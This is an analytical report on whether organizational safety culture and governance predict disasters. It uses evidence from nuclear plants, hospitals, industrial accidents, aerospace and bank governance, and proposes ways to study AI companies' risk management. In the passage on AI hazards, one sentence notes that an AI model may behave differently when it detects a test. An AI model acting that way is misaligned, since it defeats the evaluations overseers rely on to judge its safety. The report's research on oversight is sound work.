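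Nuclear power offers a closer comparison, because its regulator tracks faults that could lead to a serious accident. An earlier review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found more evidence that culture affects safety at chemical plants than at nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed 2,876 workers at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear plant in the country, for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014). They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 48% responded. No published survey of AI staff has matched that response rate. They then compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

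| Study | What researchers compared | Which came first | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Group safety climate and accidents or injuries | Mostly measured together | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group safety climate and injuries | Climate | −0.24 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group safety climate and injuries | Injuries | −0.29 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Safety culture and unplanned reactor shutdowns | Same year | −0.37 |
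| Morrow and colleagues | Safety culture and unplanned reactor shutdowns | Culture | −0.27 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Safety culture and chemical impurities in plant systems | Same year | −0.27 |
| Morrow and colleagues | Safety culture and chemical impurities in plant systems | Culture | −0.45 |

The survey score had a statistically significant correlation with seven of the 11 measures in the following year. But Morrow and colleagues did not adjust for how each plant was already performing. At a plant with many shutdowns in 2010, the shutdowns may have demoralized staff that summer, and the same mechanical problems may have caused more shutdowns in 2011. If the number of shutdowns at a plant in one year had a correlation of 0.5 with the number in the next, holding the 2010 figure constant would shrink the correlation between culture and later shutdowns from −0.27 to about −0.11. On the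 same assumption, the correlation with chemical impurities would shrink only to −0.38, so culture may predict some kinds of trouble but only reflect others. Morrow and colleagues call the findings exploratory and say that a single survey cannot establish cause.

### Better hospital teams reported more errors

In the early 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found that better-run hospital teams had more medication errors, the opposite of what she had set out to show. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her study, published in 1996. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's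 coaching tended to have more errors (a correlation of 0.74), and adjusting for how ill the patients were did not weaken the result.

Edmondson concluded that the better teams were more willing to admit mistakes, rather than more prone to making them. Two further findings support this. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because staff reported them, but 0.31, which is not statistically significant, for errors that investigators could also find in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception.

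Some units with few recorded errors were unpleasant places to work. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that a nurse who made a mistake in one of the more punitive units said the response made her feel like a naughty two-year-old. The article also notes that these differences appeared within a single hospital, so they had more to do with local managers than with the institution. An AI company could likewise have an open safety research team and a frightened product team, and a single rating for the whole company would then be misleading.

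Eight units is a tiny sample, and Edmondson could not measure how many errors staff actually made. Her study does not establish that open teams are safer. It establishes that a count of known problems combines two quantities:

known problems = actual problems × share that come to light

A unit that makes 10 errors and reports 80% of them records eight, while a unit that makes 20 and reports 20% records four and looks twice as safe. Counts of reported errors can therefore rank organizations in the wrong order when their reporting rates differ by more than their error rates. Counts of AI companies' incidents have the same flaw, unless someone outside the company can find problems independently, as the chart reviewers did. A more useful measure might be the share of a company's incidents that it found before anyone else did.

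It also matters whether staff complain inside the organization or to outsiders. At the nuclear plants, workers who saw less of a "questioning attitude" around them sent more safety complaints to the NRC, both that year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go to the regulator when they lose confidence in their employer's own procedures. Many complaints to outsiders are therefore more likely to be a bad sign than many internal reports, which can be a good one. By that standard, the open letters and resignations at AI companies are more worrying than heated internal arguments would be.

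### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a drum that vented directly into the air, and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that all of the dead were in or near trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum. It blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP.

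BP's executives had thought safety was improving because fewer workers were getting hurt. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said BP judged its safety by injuries to individuals, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Injury figures are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances contained. A company can prevent falls with handrails and training while its pressure equipment decays. According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, the drum dated from the 1950s, attempts to replace it had failed because of cost, and executives had challenged the refinery to cut its budget by 25% for 2005.

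Merritt said that BP's directors and top executives "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits (Claims Journal, 2007). Giving an AI company's directors their own sources of information would solve the first problem but not the second.

Government inspectors relied on the same misleading figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrated on sites with high injury rates. CBS News reported that OSHA had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998, even though several fatal accidents had occurred at the plant in 30 years.

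A few months before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed the refinery's workers at the plant manager's request and found an exceptional fear of dying on the job. This is better evidence than most of what emerged later, because the consultants recorded it before anyone knew what would happen.

One accident cannot show that injury rates are generally a poor guide to disasters. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, tested the relationship at 1,086 American chemical facilities. They compared each facility's injury and illness rate for 1996–2000 with its record of serious chemical accidents, such as those that killed people or forced evacuations, accounting for how much dangerous material it stored. They found only weak evidence that facilities with good everyday safety had fewer major accidents. In the nuclear study, which points the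 same way, the injury rate was the only one of the 11 measures that had no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year.

This also limits what we can learn from the large meta-analyses. They mostly cover everyday injuries, so even a reliable link between safety climate and those injuries would not show that safety climate predicts explosions.

AI companies have their own everyday safety figures, including how often a chatbot gives offensive answers, refuses harmless requests or leaks personal data. Customers notice these failures quickly, so managers have good commercial reasons to reduce them. Reducing them doesn't show that a company can contain a model skilled at hacking, but it could give directors the same false confidence that BP's directors had.

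### What happened to engineers' warnings

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and did not want to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers criticized the evidence as weak. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company withdrew its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the engineers' objection.

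After years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, despite appearances. Earlier shuttles had returned with damaged O-rings, and each safe return persuaded engineers as well as managers to tolerate a little more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, the accident gives little support to the character claim, because fairly honest people following procedures still reached a disastrous decision.

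NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger accident. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers made three requests for images of the wing, but managers never obtained any. One engineer wrote an email protesting the decision but did not send it because he was reluctant to bypass his managers. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing another seven astronauts. The accident board found that the safety office lacked the independence and authority to challenge the shuttle program. Judging a company by whether it has a safety committee can therefore be misleading.

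The board also criticized NASA for requiring engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring the program to prove that it was safe. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

Boeing did not pass some of the most important warnings about its 737 MAX to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The plane had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept the design, and congressional investigators found that it had not given the FAA the simulator result. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

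The FAA had let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like the Texas City survey, this one was done before the disaster. Boeing's board had no committee dedicated to aircraft safety until after the second crash, which fits the structure claim. However, NASA's experience shows that creating such a body is not enough.

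At NASA and Boeing, the people who understood the danger had the least power to act on it, and their warnings weakened or stopped as they passed up the hierarchy. None of these cases depended on a chief executive lying to the board.

### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries start from a disaster, so they can show that warnings were ignored beforehand but not how often ignored warnings lead to disaster. Engineers on any large project raise worries that managers overrule, usually without harm. Suppose managers overrule a serious warning on 90% of comparable projects. Even if this had no effect on safety, four accidents chosen at random would all have such a warning in their history 66% of the time. If managers did so on only 20% of projects, the figure would be 0.2%, and finding an overruled warning before all four accidents would be strong evidence of a link. Inquiries almost never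 report how often managers overrule serious warnings on comparable projects. Texas City, Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX are also not a random sample, because they are famous partly for their ignored warnings.

The Challenger engineers ran into the same problem on the night before the launch. They discussed the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings, and because some of those had taken place in warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later added the undamaged flights, which revealed the link to temperature. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

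Hindsight also distorts how people read documents. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more foreseeable, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. An investigator who reads a worried email after a crash is prone to the same bias, and also doesn't see the hundreds of equally worried emails about parts that never failed.

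Investigators may also blame culture because it can explain almost any accident. A National Academies committee concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important factor in Japan's 2011 disaster. That may be true, but any culture looks weak after a bad outcome. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that serious accidents are inevitable under any management. If so, a disaster is weaker evidence of bad governance than investigators usually assume.

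Comparisons with organizations that avoided disaster can help show whether an organization's decisions matter. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the center of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of similar height, but it shut down safely. Its owner, a different company, had built it on higher ground after an engineer insisted on allowing for larger waves. This comparison is better evidence than Fukushima's history alone, although it is a single pair that people picked out afterward. The Columbia board also compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine programs, which had much better safety records. It found that the Navy gave its technical authorities more independence from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

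### Which lessons apply to AI companies

The evidence on how organizations pass on warnings probably applies best to AI companies, because it depends more on hierarchies and deadlines than on technology. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff also saw early signs of trouble, explained each one separately and let testing continue. Research on near misses suggests that this mistake is common. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge a manager who made the same decisions on a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one. How an AI company responds to a near miss may therefore be a better guide to how it manages risk than whether it has one.

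AI hazards are much less well understood than those at a refinery. Refinery engineers know which vapors explode and can inspect equipment against standards based on earlier accidents. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. An AI company with an excellent safety culture could therefore miss a danger that nobody understands, which would weaken the link between governance and catastrophe. But poor standards also leave more to managers' judgment, so managers' attitudes could matter more than they do at a refinery. No existing data can show which effect is larger.

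AI companies also lack comparable records. The nuclear researchers had 63 sites doing similar work with reactors that change little from year to year. The largest AI scorecard covers nine companies, whose models become outdated within months. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods. A survey at a fast-changing AI company might lose its predictive value even sooner.

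Perhaps the greatest difference from AI is how much access outsiders have. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. In the nuclear study, seven of the 11 measures came from the regulator and four from an industry body that collects data from all the plants, so a secretive plant could not improve its results by publishing less, as an AI company sometimes can. The Chemical Safety Board did not need BP to select it to investigate Texas City, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic selected their own outside investigators after the 2026 incidents. The board was still tracking its Texas City recommendations 20 years later, when it had closed 25 of the 26, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

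Access does not guarantee good oversight. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not fixed. The agency still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash came less than five months after the first.

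## Evidence from banks and corporate misconduct

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 allows a fairer test than accident inquiries, which begin with a disaster and look backward for its causes. Banks had described their boards, committees and risk officers in public filings before anyone knew which banks would suffer most, so hindsight could not affect what a bank had written in 2006. A rare, severe shock then hit nearly all of them at once, and researchers could count both the well-governed and the badly governed banks that did badly.

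The substitute outcomes in this research are falls in banks' share prices, bank failures, corrected company accounts, lawsuits and fraud. Most of these are harder to conceal than a poor safety test result. But none involves physical danger, and a falling share price measures harm to shareholders rather than to the public.

### The standing of risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer monitors risks across the whole business. The job resembles that of an AI company's head of safety, since both may have to restrain colleagues who bring in revenue. At banks, traders and executives can earn large bonuses from bets that usually make money but occasionally cause enormous losses.

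Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether the risk officer's power makes a difference. They studied 72 of the 100 largest American banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets, and combined six facts about each one into an index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
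- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk. Before adjusting for size or type of business, the figures imply a correlation of about −0.27 between the index and tail risk. If a low score and high tail risk each occur half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so a low score would raise a one-in-three suspicion of high tail risk to 47%.

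Cautious banks may choose both safer investments and stronger risk officers, so Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13% lower the next year. A permanently cautious culture cannot explain that result, but a change in attitude could, because a bank that had suffered losses might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that a change in attitude was not the whole explanation, although Ellul and Yerramilli concede that its effect is very hard to separate from that of stronger risk management.

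By 2008 all of the banks had a risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Risk officers' pay still varied, and in 2009 they were among the five best-paid executives at 43.5% of the banks.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom risk officers reported to in a sample of 85 American banks. At seven banks, the risk officer reported directly to the board. Between July 2007 and December 2008, these banks' share returns were about 24 percentage points better than those of otherwise similar banks that disclosed no such reporting line. At six banks, the risk officer reported to the chief executive, and returns were about 28 points worse.

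Thirteen banks are too few for a firm conclusion. Aebi and colleagues also collected 19 governance measures, and about one in 20 will look statistically significant by luck. The reporting line still mattered when they used profits instead of share prices, which makes luck a little less likely as the explanation.

Merely having a risk committee did not help. In the same sample, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points worse, while each meeting it held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points better. On those estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average committee met about four times. Having a risk officer among the top executives made no measurable difference either, which conflicts with Ellul and Yerramilli's decision to give credit for executive rank.

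If the result on reporting lines is right, it supports Schuett's proposal for an internal audit team that reports to the board. Schuett also cites studies that link such teams to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the arrangement that did worse, since it advises a chief executive who can decide without it.

### Boards that served shareholders

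Conventional measures of a good board did not identify the safer banks. In *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz (2009) studied 98 large banks in 20 countries, using 2006 data from the Corporate Governance Quotient, a rating sold to investors. Banks with boards rated more shareholder-friendly lost more in the crisis. Stulz (2012) reports the same result for 164 banks in 31 countries.

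Reverse causation is unlikely, because banks did not choose their 2006 directors in anticipation of the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that these boards encouraged risks that investors liked at the time. The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis had gained an average of 33% in 2006 before losing 87%, while the quarter that did best had gained 8% before losing 17%.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), the published version of the study, found that banks with shareholder-friendly boards had been no less risky than other banks before the crisis, but it did not show that their boards had sought out more risk.

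Some careful boards may also look bad when judged by share prices. Erkens, Hung and Matos, whose work Aebi and colleagues summarize, found that financial firms with more independent directors had worse returns. Those firms also raised more new capital during the crisis, which cost existing shareholders money but made lenders safer. However, Cornett and colleagues studied about 300 American banks and found that those with more independent boards did better.

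The conflict of interest is probably greater at an AI company, where a catastrophe would harm far more people than just the shareholders. A board that serves shareholders well might therefore accept more catastrophic risk than a weaker board. OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters, but they may struggle to do so when billions of dollars are at stake.

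### Banks that did badly twice

A bank's losses in an earlier crisis predicted its later losses quite well. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) followed 347 American banks from 1998, when Russia's default caused a worldwide panic, to the crisis of 2007–2008. For every percentage point of share value a bank lost in 1998, it lost an extra 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation worse was also 5 percentage points more likely to fail, a large difference when only 7.5% of the banks failed.

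The link came mainly from the fifth of banks that had done worst in 1998. Losses that year were predictive only among the larger half of the banks in the sample.

Keeping the same chief executive did not explain why some banks did badly twice. At 43% of the banks, the chief executive of 1998 was still in charge in 2006, but Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no sign that the link between performance in the two crises was stronger at those banks. This counts against the character claim, because the weakness seems to have been in the organization and to have persisted after the chief executive left. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) describe the findings as consistent with a "risk culture" that lasts, a business model that lasts, or both. The banks that did badly twice tended to borrow more, rely more on short-term funding and grow faster.

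Executives' assurances that they had learned from past crises were unreliable. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in the 1998 and 2008 crises. In March 2008 he said, "We learned a ton in '98," and the bank went bankrupt that September. Similarly, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks in their sample with high tail risk in 1998 gave their risk officers less standing over the next decade than other banks did, and did not strengthen the role any faster.

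This suggests checking whether the controls an AI company adopts after an incident are still in place years later. The comparison is imperfect because banks' losses in 1998 were public, while some AI incidents stay hidden.

### Commercial governance ratings

Investors have long paid for ratings of corporate governance. Institutional Shareholder Services, which produced the Corporate Governance Quotient, said its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses at Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud.

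*Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested whether four commercial governance ratings from the end of 2005 predicted later events. Each rating covered between 1,565 and 6,714 American companies. The events included class-action lawsuits and restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

The commercial firms' ratings barely agreed with one another. One pair of ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but the other five pairs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. The firms were therefore measuring different things, measuring them badly, or both. The grades on AI company scorecards agree far more closely, but shared impressions and differences in disclosure may explain much of that.

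The rating from GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) predicted restatements best. Daines and colleagues first used ordinary financial data, such as a company's debt and size, to flag companies with at least a 10% estimated chance of a restatement. They then added the rating. The table shows their counts and the implied likelihood ratios.

| Information used | Companies that restated, and were flagged | Companies that did not restate, but were flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
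|---|---|---|---|
| Financial data | 11 of 108 (10%) | 87 of 1,381 (6%) | 1.6 |
| Financial data and the GMI rating | 28 of 108 (26%) | 212 of 1,381 (15%) | 1.7 |

With the rating, the method caught more of the companies that went on to restate their accounts, but it also raised many more false alarms. A flag was hardly more informative than before. Predicting that no company would restate its accounts would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the method with the rating.

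The Corporate Governance Quotient did worse. It showed no link with restatements in the main test, though it did show one among the 1,523 companies that had all four ratings. The published version of *Rating the Ratings* concludes that such rankings do not give shareholders useful information.

### Do specific measures predict better?

Banks provide the best comparison between general measures of governance and specific measures of who can challenge risk-taking, because two of the studies tested both kinds on the same banks. One of the general measures was the G-Index, which counts how many of 24 takeover defenses and other limits on shareholders' rights a company has. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the G-Index and tail risk, even in calculations where the risk officer's standing predicted tail risk. Aebi and colleagues found that banks' returns during the crisis were linked to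 the risk officer's reporting line but not to the G-Index.

The commercial ratings partly support the same pattern. Audit Integrity's rating, which concentrated on accounting risk, modestly predicted both restatements and lawsuits. But a narrow focus was not enough by itself, because the audit section of the Corporate Governance Quotient did not predict restatements.

Measures of the risk officer's authority and how often the committee met worked best, while those that only recorded whether a position or committee existed did poorly. An AI company's safety committee is therefore weak evidence of how the company manages catastrophic risk until outsiders know what the committee can stop, who informs it and how often it meets.

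The comparison is somewhat unfair to general ratings, because the G-Index mostly measures how easily shareholders can replace managers and was not designed to predict a banking collapse. Its failure to do so is therefore only weak evidence against ratings of AI companies that cover whistleblowing and safety oversight.

### Executives' conduct outside work

The banking studies provide little evidence about personal honesty. In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) studied it by hiring investigators to run background checks on executives. They compared 109 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had accused of fraudulent reporting with 109 similar companies that it had not.

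Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to be named by the SEC as perpetrators of fraud. The records included drunk driving, drug charges, domestic violence and speeding tickets, and the result held when the researchers counted only speeding tickets. It also held when they compared the chief executive with the finance chief at each of 75 companies that had committed fraud, and differences between companies cannot explain that result.

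Executives who owned expensive houses, cars or boats were no more likely than others to commit fraud themselves. But when the chief executive owned such goods, other insiders committed more fraud and the company made more unintentional accounting errors. Both problems grew the longer the chief executive stayed, and there was some evidence that the board's monitoring weakened too. Davidson and colleagues interpret owning luxury goods as a sign that a chief executive runs a looser organization.

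The results on legal records are some of the better evidence for the character claim, because conduct in one setting predicted misconduct in a very different one. But a chief executive's legal record did not predict unintentional errors or fraud by other people, and the failures before the Hugging Face breach looked more like errors than fraud. Whether leaders own luxury goods would be little use for comparing AI companies, since many of those leaders are extremely rich.

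Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud* reports that in an early draft of the study, fraud was about 120% more likely under chief executives with a record. Because fraud is rare, most chief executives with a record would still run companies that don't commit it. If 1% of companies run by people with clean records committed fraud, 2.2% of those run by people with a record would, and nearly 98% would not. Davidson and colleagues warn that their sample is too small, and contains too many frauds, to show the size of the effect among companies generally. They could study only frauds that the SEC had detected.

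Dey (2022) recommends that boards pay attention to executives' private behavior, citing later research that links it to insider trading and other risky activities. According to the American Accounting Association's *Do Auditors View Off-the-Clock Misbehavior by Company Leadership as a Signal*, auditors already treat personal misconduct as a possible warning, though their belief in the link doesn't show that it exists.

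### Internal complaints and later lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed records from a large provider of whistleblowing hotlines. They found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less in those they did face. More reports were therefore a good sign, as in the hospitals where better teams recorded more medication errors.

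Managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it leads to a lawsuit. But companies that treat staff well may have more reports and less wrongdoing even if the reports prevent nothing. Many hotline reports concern personnel matters, and most lawsuits are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Even so, the finding gives outsiders a reason to ask AI companies how often staff use their reporting channels, not just whether the channels exist. A company with thousands of employees and almost no reports would deserve suspicion. It would also help to know what share of reports led managers to change something, since a rising number of reports can be a good or a bad sign.

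### Why banks are only a partial guide

Banks can measure their risks much more easily than AI companies can. Most of their investments have market prices, and decades of records show how often borrowers default. A risk officer can tell the board roughly how much the bank would lose if house prices fell by a fifth. Nobody can give an AI company's board a comparable figure, so giving the head of safety more authority may help less than giving risk officers more authority did at banks.

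The crisis was also a single event. Thousands of banks suffered from the same collapse in American mortgages, so a practice that protected banks in 2008 might not protect them from something else. Ellul and Yerramilli's study covers a longer period, which reduces this problem, but it still concerns financial losses.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found that banks did better if they had more capital to absorb losses and more deposits, which are a steadier source of money than short-term loans. These buffers can protect a bank even when its directors misjudge a risk. The nearest equivalents for AI companies are probably safeguards such as strong containment and monitoring, which can limit the damage from a bad decision. Governance still matters, because a company has to keep paying for these safeguards in years when nothing goes wrong. Investors may not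 encourage that spending, since Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between a bank's risk controls and its share returns outside the crisis years.

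## What data and study designs could test the link

The bank studies compared dozens or hundreds of banks after a crisis that had hit nearly all of them. There are only about nine large AI developers, and no AI catastrophe has occurred. That makes some studies unworkable, but others could produce useful evidence within a few years.

### Why waiting for a catastrophe fails

Suppose four companies each operate for five years and none causes a catastrophe, which makes 20 company-years. If every company has the same chance p of causing one in any given year, and the years are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰. At 95% confidence, the data rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they still allow is:

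(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Five years without a catastrophe at any of the four companies would be compatible with each company having a 14% chance of causing one per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the four would cause a catastrophe in a given year would be 45%.

A clean record is even less useful for comparing companies. If two of the four are well governed and two are badly governed, each pair has only 10 company-years, and the limit for each pair rises to 26%. The data would be consistent with no risk in one pair and a 26% risk per company per year in the other. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 company-years, or 33 years for nine companies.

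The first catastrophe would not settle the question either, because there would be a 50% chance of it happening at a badly governed company even if governance made no difference.

### What nine companies can show

Substitute outcomes remove the need for a catastrophe, but they do not create more companies. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation r across n companies is statistically significant if r√(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²) exceeds a critical value, which is 2.365 for nine companies. Solving for r gives:

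r = 2.365 ÷ √(2.365² + 7) ≈ 0.67

With only four companies, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The scorecard correlation of 0.90 is significant with nine companies, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but raters' shared impressions could still explain it.

In a study of nine companies, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and most of the links that researchers found at banks and hazardous workplaces were much weaker. If the true correlation for AI companies is 0.3, a nine-company study would detect it only about 12% of the time, and any significant result would overstate it at least twofold. A study would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

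Researchers can partly compensate by measuring each company many times. Suppose governance correlates at 0.7 with the underlying quality of a company's risk management, and keeping one safety commitment correlates at 0.2 with keeping another. A study that checked one commitment per company would find an average correlation of about 0.31 between governance and keeping commitments. Checking 20 per company would raise it to about 0.64.

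### Designs that could work

Researchers could score every company's governance as it stood on December 31, 2026, publish the scores, and then follow incidents through 2028. They would record separately the disputes that involved safety information, safety decisions, or neither. For each company, they would measure the share of incidents it found before anyone else did and how long each incident went unnoticed, rather than the number of incidents. They would compare companies that ran similar numbers of tests. The main weakness is that two or three unusual incidents could decide the result.

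Researchers could ask forecasters to predict whether companies will keep specific commitments, register the forecasts before the deadlines, and randomly assign the forecasters to two groups. One group would see each company's size, published policies and record of keeping promises. The other would also see how the company's leaders had treated oversight and dissent. If that extra evidence is informative, the second group should have lower Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a kept commitment counts as 1 and a broken one as 0.

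Even if governance mattered, using it would improve forecasts only slightly. Suppose companies with a governance warning sign keep 40% of their commitments and the others keep 60%. Forecasters who ignore the sign and always say 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, while those who use it perfectly would get 0.24 (lower is better). It would take several hundred commitments to distinguish that difference from luck.

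Forecasters also need commitments that someone can judge as kept or broken. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these agreements plausibly meet OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord but not Altman's promise, so the answer to a forecasting question would depend on which pledge it used.

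The main weakness of this design is that companies choose what to promise. Anthropic aims to finish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by December 15, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anyone can check whether it meets that date, but they will learn almost nothing from the result about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

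Studying one company through a change of leaders removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. Researchers could measure how quickly staff respond to safety alerts before and after a new chief executive or board arrives, then subtract the change at companies that kept their leaders. If the share of alerts handled within an hour rises from 50% to 70% under a new chief executive, but from 50% to 65% at companies that kept their leaders, the new chief executive can explain only 5 of the 20 percentage points.

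Comparing a company's risk management before and after a change of leader is the best test of the character claim, which implies that risk management should change when the leader does. The main weakness of this test is that companies often replace leaders after trouble, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one whoever is in charge. Departures due to retirement or illness would be less affected by this problem, but there will be few of them. Even so, if all six of six companies changed in the predicted direction, the result would be fairly persuasive, because luck alone would produce it only 1.6% of the time.

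A repeated anonymous survey could measure the share of safety staff who agree that they could oppose a release without harming their careers, and researchers could compare that share across companies and from year to year. Unlike the existing AIWI survey, this one would have to record each respondent's employer and invite a random sample from a full staff list. The main weakness is that outsiders cannot get a staff list without the company's help, so the companies with the most to hide could refuse. Samples would also be small. If 20 out of 100 respondents at a company said they were afraid to object, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

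Asking the companies is easier but much less informative. The Future of Life Institute asked five of them the same 16 questions about whistleblowing. Z.ai preferred not to answer. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave the most favorable answer available when asked whether their whistleblowing teams could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders cannot check these answers, which also do not distinguish the four companies from one another.

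One team could score each company's governance from documents with the names removed, while a second team scores its testing, monitoring and incident handling without seeing the first team's material. Researchers would then compare the two sets of scores across companies. This design deals better than any scorecard has with the halo effect, in which a rater's good impression of a company in one area raises its scores in others. But raters will still recognize some companies, such as OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive and took him back five days later. Researchers could ask raters to guess each company's name and check whether the link persists among those who guessed wrong. They would also need private material from every company, because otherwise both teams would give higher scores to companies that publish more.

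### What regulators collect

Some of that private material now goes to governments. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

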